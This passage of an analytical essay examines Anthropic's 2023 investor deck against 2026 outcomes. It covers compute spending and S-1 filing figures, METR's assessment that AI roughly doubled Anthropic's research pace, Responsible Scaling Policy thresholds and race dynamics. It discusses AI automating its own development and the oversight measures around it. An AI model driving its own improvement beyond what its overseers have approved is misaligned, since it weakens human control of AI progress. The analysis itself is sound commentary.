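Salaries and other costs add to the compute spending. In 2024, Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.98 billion and revenue of roughly $0.4 billion, so its costs were about $3.4 billion, of which compute made up a little over 70%. At that ratio, Anthropic spent $2.5 billion to $3 billion in total over the 18 months, far above the forecast. The total may include share-based pay, which uses no cash.

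The forecast is much more accurate if the 18 months began in autumn 2022, soon after Anthropic committed to selling products. The period then covers all of 2023 and about three months on either side. By the same method, compute cost $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion and total spending was perhaps $1 billion to $1.5 billion. This period also ends around when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, so if Anthropic wrote the deck that early, it predicted the cost of reaching such a model quite accurately.

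### Spending in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the $1 billion was a small sum for Anthropic. The table combines the annual figures above with those from the registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026 and amended in November.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | about $0.4 billion | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | $4.6 billion | $8.06 billion |
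| January–June 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |
| July–September 2026 | nearly $10 billion | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the figures for the first half of 2026 and puts compute spending in the same months of 2025 at $2.33 billion. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year by You's calculation, compared with threefold at OpenAI. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $1 billion on compute every nine or ten days.

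As at OpenAI in 2024, most of this money goes to research and development. Less than a third of the $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), which leaves around $6 billion. If final runs took a tenth of that, they cost about $600 million in six months, enough for four runs of 10^26 operations at the $140 million each estimated above. Amodei's figure of tens of billions of dollars therefore fits Anthropic's yearly compute spending in 2026, but not the cost of any single run it is known to have done.

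The net losses are much larger than the operating losses, mostly for accounting reasons. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of that loss reflects the increased value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in those six months. In the third quarter, the net loss was $23.3 billion, but the operating loss, which includes computing costs, was $567 million. Computing costs therefore can't account for most of the net loss, contrary to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*.

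Computing costs pushed Anthropic back into an operating loss in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts them at 58% of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), citing the amended filing, reports that about half of them, $5 billion, were for computers Anthropic rented at short notice. Anthropic said in the filing that this capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The price per chip-hour can therefore vary a lot even within one company and one quarter, and a buyer that commits early gets a better price.

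Those early commitments have grown to hundreds of billions of dollars. The September draft listed at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, and Anthropic could not avoid paying about 80% of it. By the October filing the total was roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A week later it was $895.4 billion. Rubio-Licht reports that about $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030. Some contracts also set a minimum. For example, if Anthropic uses less of Google's cloud than it agreed to, it has to pay the difference.

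Mowshowitz also counts about $141 billion raised since Anthropic was founded, with $131 billion still on hand, and concludes that the company has spent very little. This is true of investors' money so far, because customers now pay for most of the computing. But $131 billion would cover less than a third of the commitments due by 2030, so the plan depends on revenue continuing to grow.

The public offering brought in more. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic and some existing shareholders offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. The shares were priced at $83 and began trading on 19 November (Bercea, *Anthropic IPO*). The Associated Press put the enlarged offering at 980 million shares, worth about $81 billion, or sixteen times what Anthropic had hoped in 2023 to raise over two years.

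## Whether the leaders of 2025–26 became impossible to catch

In 2023 Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch. As of December 2026, no company clearly has that kind of lead. OpenAI led at the start of 2025, and by early 2026 many insiders thought Anthropic had overtaken it. But Anthropic now seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI is helping with research. If that continues, it could still produce the kind of lead Anthropic described.

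### The reasoning behind the warning

The public accounts of the deck don't explain why the developers of models that automate large parts of the economy would become impossible to catch. Automating work doesn't by itself keep competitors out. Electric motors also automated a great deal of work, and many companies made them.

Revenue is one possible link. Customers pay for automated work, so the company with the best model can buy more chips and train a better one. Todd calls this process a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* AI research is another possible link, because models can automate some of that work too, so the best model helps its developer build the next one. Both links are inferences, although the deck's commitment to selling products fits the first.

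A lead in research would be harder to overcome than a lead in revenue. A company with little revenue can raise money from investors, as Anthropic did, but it can't buy a model that a rival keeps for internal use.

The warning was about "companies", so several could lead together and still change places. It also referred to "subsequent cycles", presumably the generations of models after 2026, so it is too early for a verdict. But if Anthropic was right, followers should already be falling further behind, and new companies should be finding it harder to enter. If AI speeds up research enough, the leaders should also be pulling away from one another, because even a small difference between their models would grow.

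### Leads in 2025 lasted weeks or months

In January 2025 DeepSeek came close to the best American models. Amodei judged its V3 model about as good as American models that were seven to ten months older. He thought its R1 model, which added reinforcement learning, essentially replicated OpenAI's o1, which had first appeared, as a preview, four months earlier.

Amodei thought this parity was temporary. While reinforcement learning was still cheap, any company with a strong pretrained model could get good results from it. He expected that to end quickly as companies raised their spending on it to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

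The American leaders were close together too. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, OpenAI's o1 set a record of 142.7 in December 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it with 144.6 at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 retook the record 16 days later with 147.1. The best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so each lead equaled roughly two months of progress. The uncertainty ranges for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap, so the two may have been equally good.

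Anthropic set none of these records. Its best model when o3 came out was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 141.8. That put it about four and a half months behind o3 at the same rate of progress. Meta, the Chinese developers and xAI set no records either, despite the size of xAI's Grok-3.

xAI and DeepSeek show that newcomers could get close to the leaders. Both started in 2023, the year of TechCrunch's article, and had competitive models within about two years. But they entered before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed, so their success doesn't show that a company starting today could do the same.

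### Anthropic catches up with OpenAI

OpenAI's lead in revenue and chips does not seem to have made it hard to catch. It spent nearly three times as much on compute as Anthropic in 2024, but Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. Anthropic's lead was especially large in coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision.

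Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, writes that Anthropic used to be the Pepsi to OpenAI's Coke and has become the Coke, "for now".

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026, when users disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in three months, but that is equivalent to growing about 4.4 times a year, less than half its earlier rate. By November, one LessWrong user considered OpenAI's GPT-6.2 not far behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5, though this is only one person's impression (Grendel1209, 2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*).

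Google may have lost more ground. *My picture of the present in AI* judges its models to be substantially worse at coding, machine-learning research and working as agents. These abilities would help most in building the next model. Google held the overall benchmark record in spring 2025 and had plenty of money and chips, so those resources don't guarantee a place among the leaders.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

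The best evidence for the warning comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, a METR team with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

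Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the newer rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

Other reasonable analytical choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the data may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

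METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but says this is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

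Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic thinks at least part of its advantage is ideas that rivals could copy.

METR also compared Anthropic's recent pace with its earlier pace. The speed-up would support the 2023 warning only if rivals can't match it, which depends on what caused it.

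### Whether AI caused the speed-up

If Anthropic's models are speeding up its research, each better model should increase the company's advantage. If the speed-up came from a new training method instead, rivals can adopt it, and some may already have.

After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that large-scale reinforcement learning may explain why Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had sped up by about as much in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

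Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, and that two separate straight lines predicted the data best. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, the trend should keep getting steeper, but such a change could be too recent to show up clearly.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which owed its gains to reinforcement learning, in February 2025, well within METR's slower period. This is a difficulty for nostalgebraist, whose explanation requires large-scale reinforcement learning to have come later. That is plausible, since companies were still spending little on it in early 2025. METR also thinks that other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. METR's 80% figure refers to the current pace, so the two accounts disagree more about what sustains the speed-up than about how it began.

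A single very good model could also explain part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that a jump with no lasting change in pace could fit the public models alone, but says Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

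If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the rate at which methods improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that better methods are only one source of growth in effective compute. Suppose compute multipliers, the gains from better methods, normally provide two thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and training compute provides the rest. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to grow 2.5 times as fast to double total growth. If each normally provides half, the multipliers have to grow three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

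Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

Making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, but people don't judge their own productivity very reliably.

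Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives a more cautious estimate, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code is of similar quality, Kwa concludes that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. This is a lower bound, so it is compatible with Cotra's figure but is only weak evidence for it.

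### Whether rivals can keep up

Even if AI is responsible, Anthropic doesn't keep all the benefit, because it sells its models. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that most people at Google DeepMind may use Anthropic's models under a compute deal, and that Anthropic's public models may help engineers more than OpenAI's internal ones do.

Anthropic keeps its newest models to itself for a while. In December 2026 it disclosed an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3, as Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. At the recent trend of about 29 points a year, the gap is almost three months of progress. That is a useful head start, but other companies have unreleased models too.

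OpenAI is also using far more AI in its research. Its researchers' use of coding tools and tokens has risen about 900% since July, according to company figures cited by Grendel1209. Code output per contributor has also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because a company with models nearly as good as Anthropic's should be getting a similar speed-up.

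This weakens the case that Anthropic alone is pulling ahead. If OpenAI is getting a similar speed-up, Anthropic isn't leaving it behind. Otherwise, coding agents may explain less of Anthropic's progress than METR thinks. But the deck predicted only that a small group of leaders would pull away from everyone else, and that could still be happening.

The levelling-off in experiments may also mean that chips are the limit, which would make money matter more. Anthropic's 18-month budget from 2023 would now pay for less than two weeks of its compute. Parekh describes three giant AI share offerings: SpaceX's in June, Anthropic's, and OpenAI's, which he expected in 2027. A new company would have to compete with all three for investors and chips.

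American export controls also restrict which chips Chinese developers can buy. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and he expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. DeepSeek got close to the leading American companies with fewer chips, but it did so when reasoning models were still cheap to train. Overall, the evidence supports the deck's warning better for newcomers than for companies already near the front.

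### From investor pitch to business risk

Anthropic has continued to make versions of the same argument. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead over China, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones and so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He also expected several American companies to have the millions of chips they would need. His claim was weaker than the deck's, because he didn't say that one American company would shut out another.

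By Mowshowitz's account of the October 2026 registration statement, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The prospect of an uncatchable leader, which was a reason to invest in Anthropic in 2023, is now also a risk to its shareholders because another company could become that leader.

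Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. According to Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

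Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In the risk report it published in August, it said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

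### A safety company in a race

The warning about 2025/26 strengthened the early objection that Anthropic was joining a race. Any company that believed the warning had a reason to spend as fast as possible, and its rivals had the same reason.

Some critics had also understood that Anthropic would keep up with the frontier without advancing it. They had some basis for this, since *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's March 2023 essay, said that the company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had held back the first Claude. But the essay did not promise that Anthropic would never build the best model, and people still disagree about what its leaders said in private. The deck's plan for a model ten times as capable as any other is hard to reconcile with the critics' understanding.

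Anthropic replies in the same essay that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need access to such models. This is a good reason to stay near the frontier but a weaker reason to lead, because a company a few months behind would have models almost as useful for research.

In 2026 Anthropic began asking for limits on the race. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Brinsa notes that his first concern was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. This wait would directly slow the process that could make a lead permanent.

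But Anthropic won't slow down until its rivals agree to do the same. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as accepting outside evaluators inside the company, while making the other measures depend on the whole industry. This fits the 2023 warning, since a company that pauses alone might never catch up.

The share of Anthropic's compute that goes to safety research would help show whether the race serves safety. METR planned to check this during its assessment, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR reached a conclusion.
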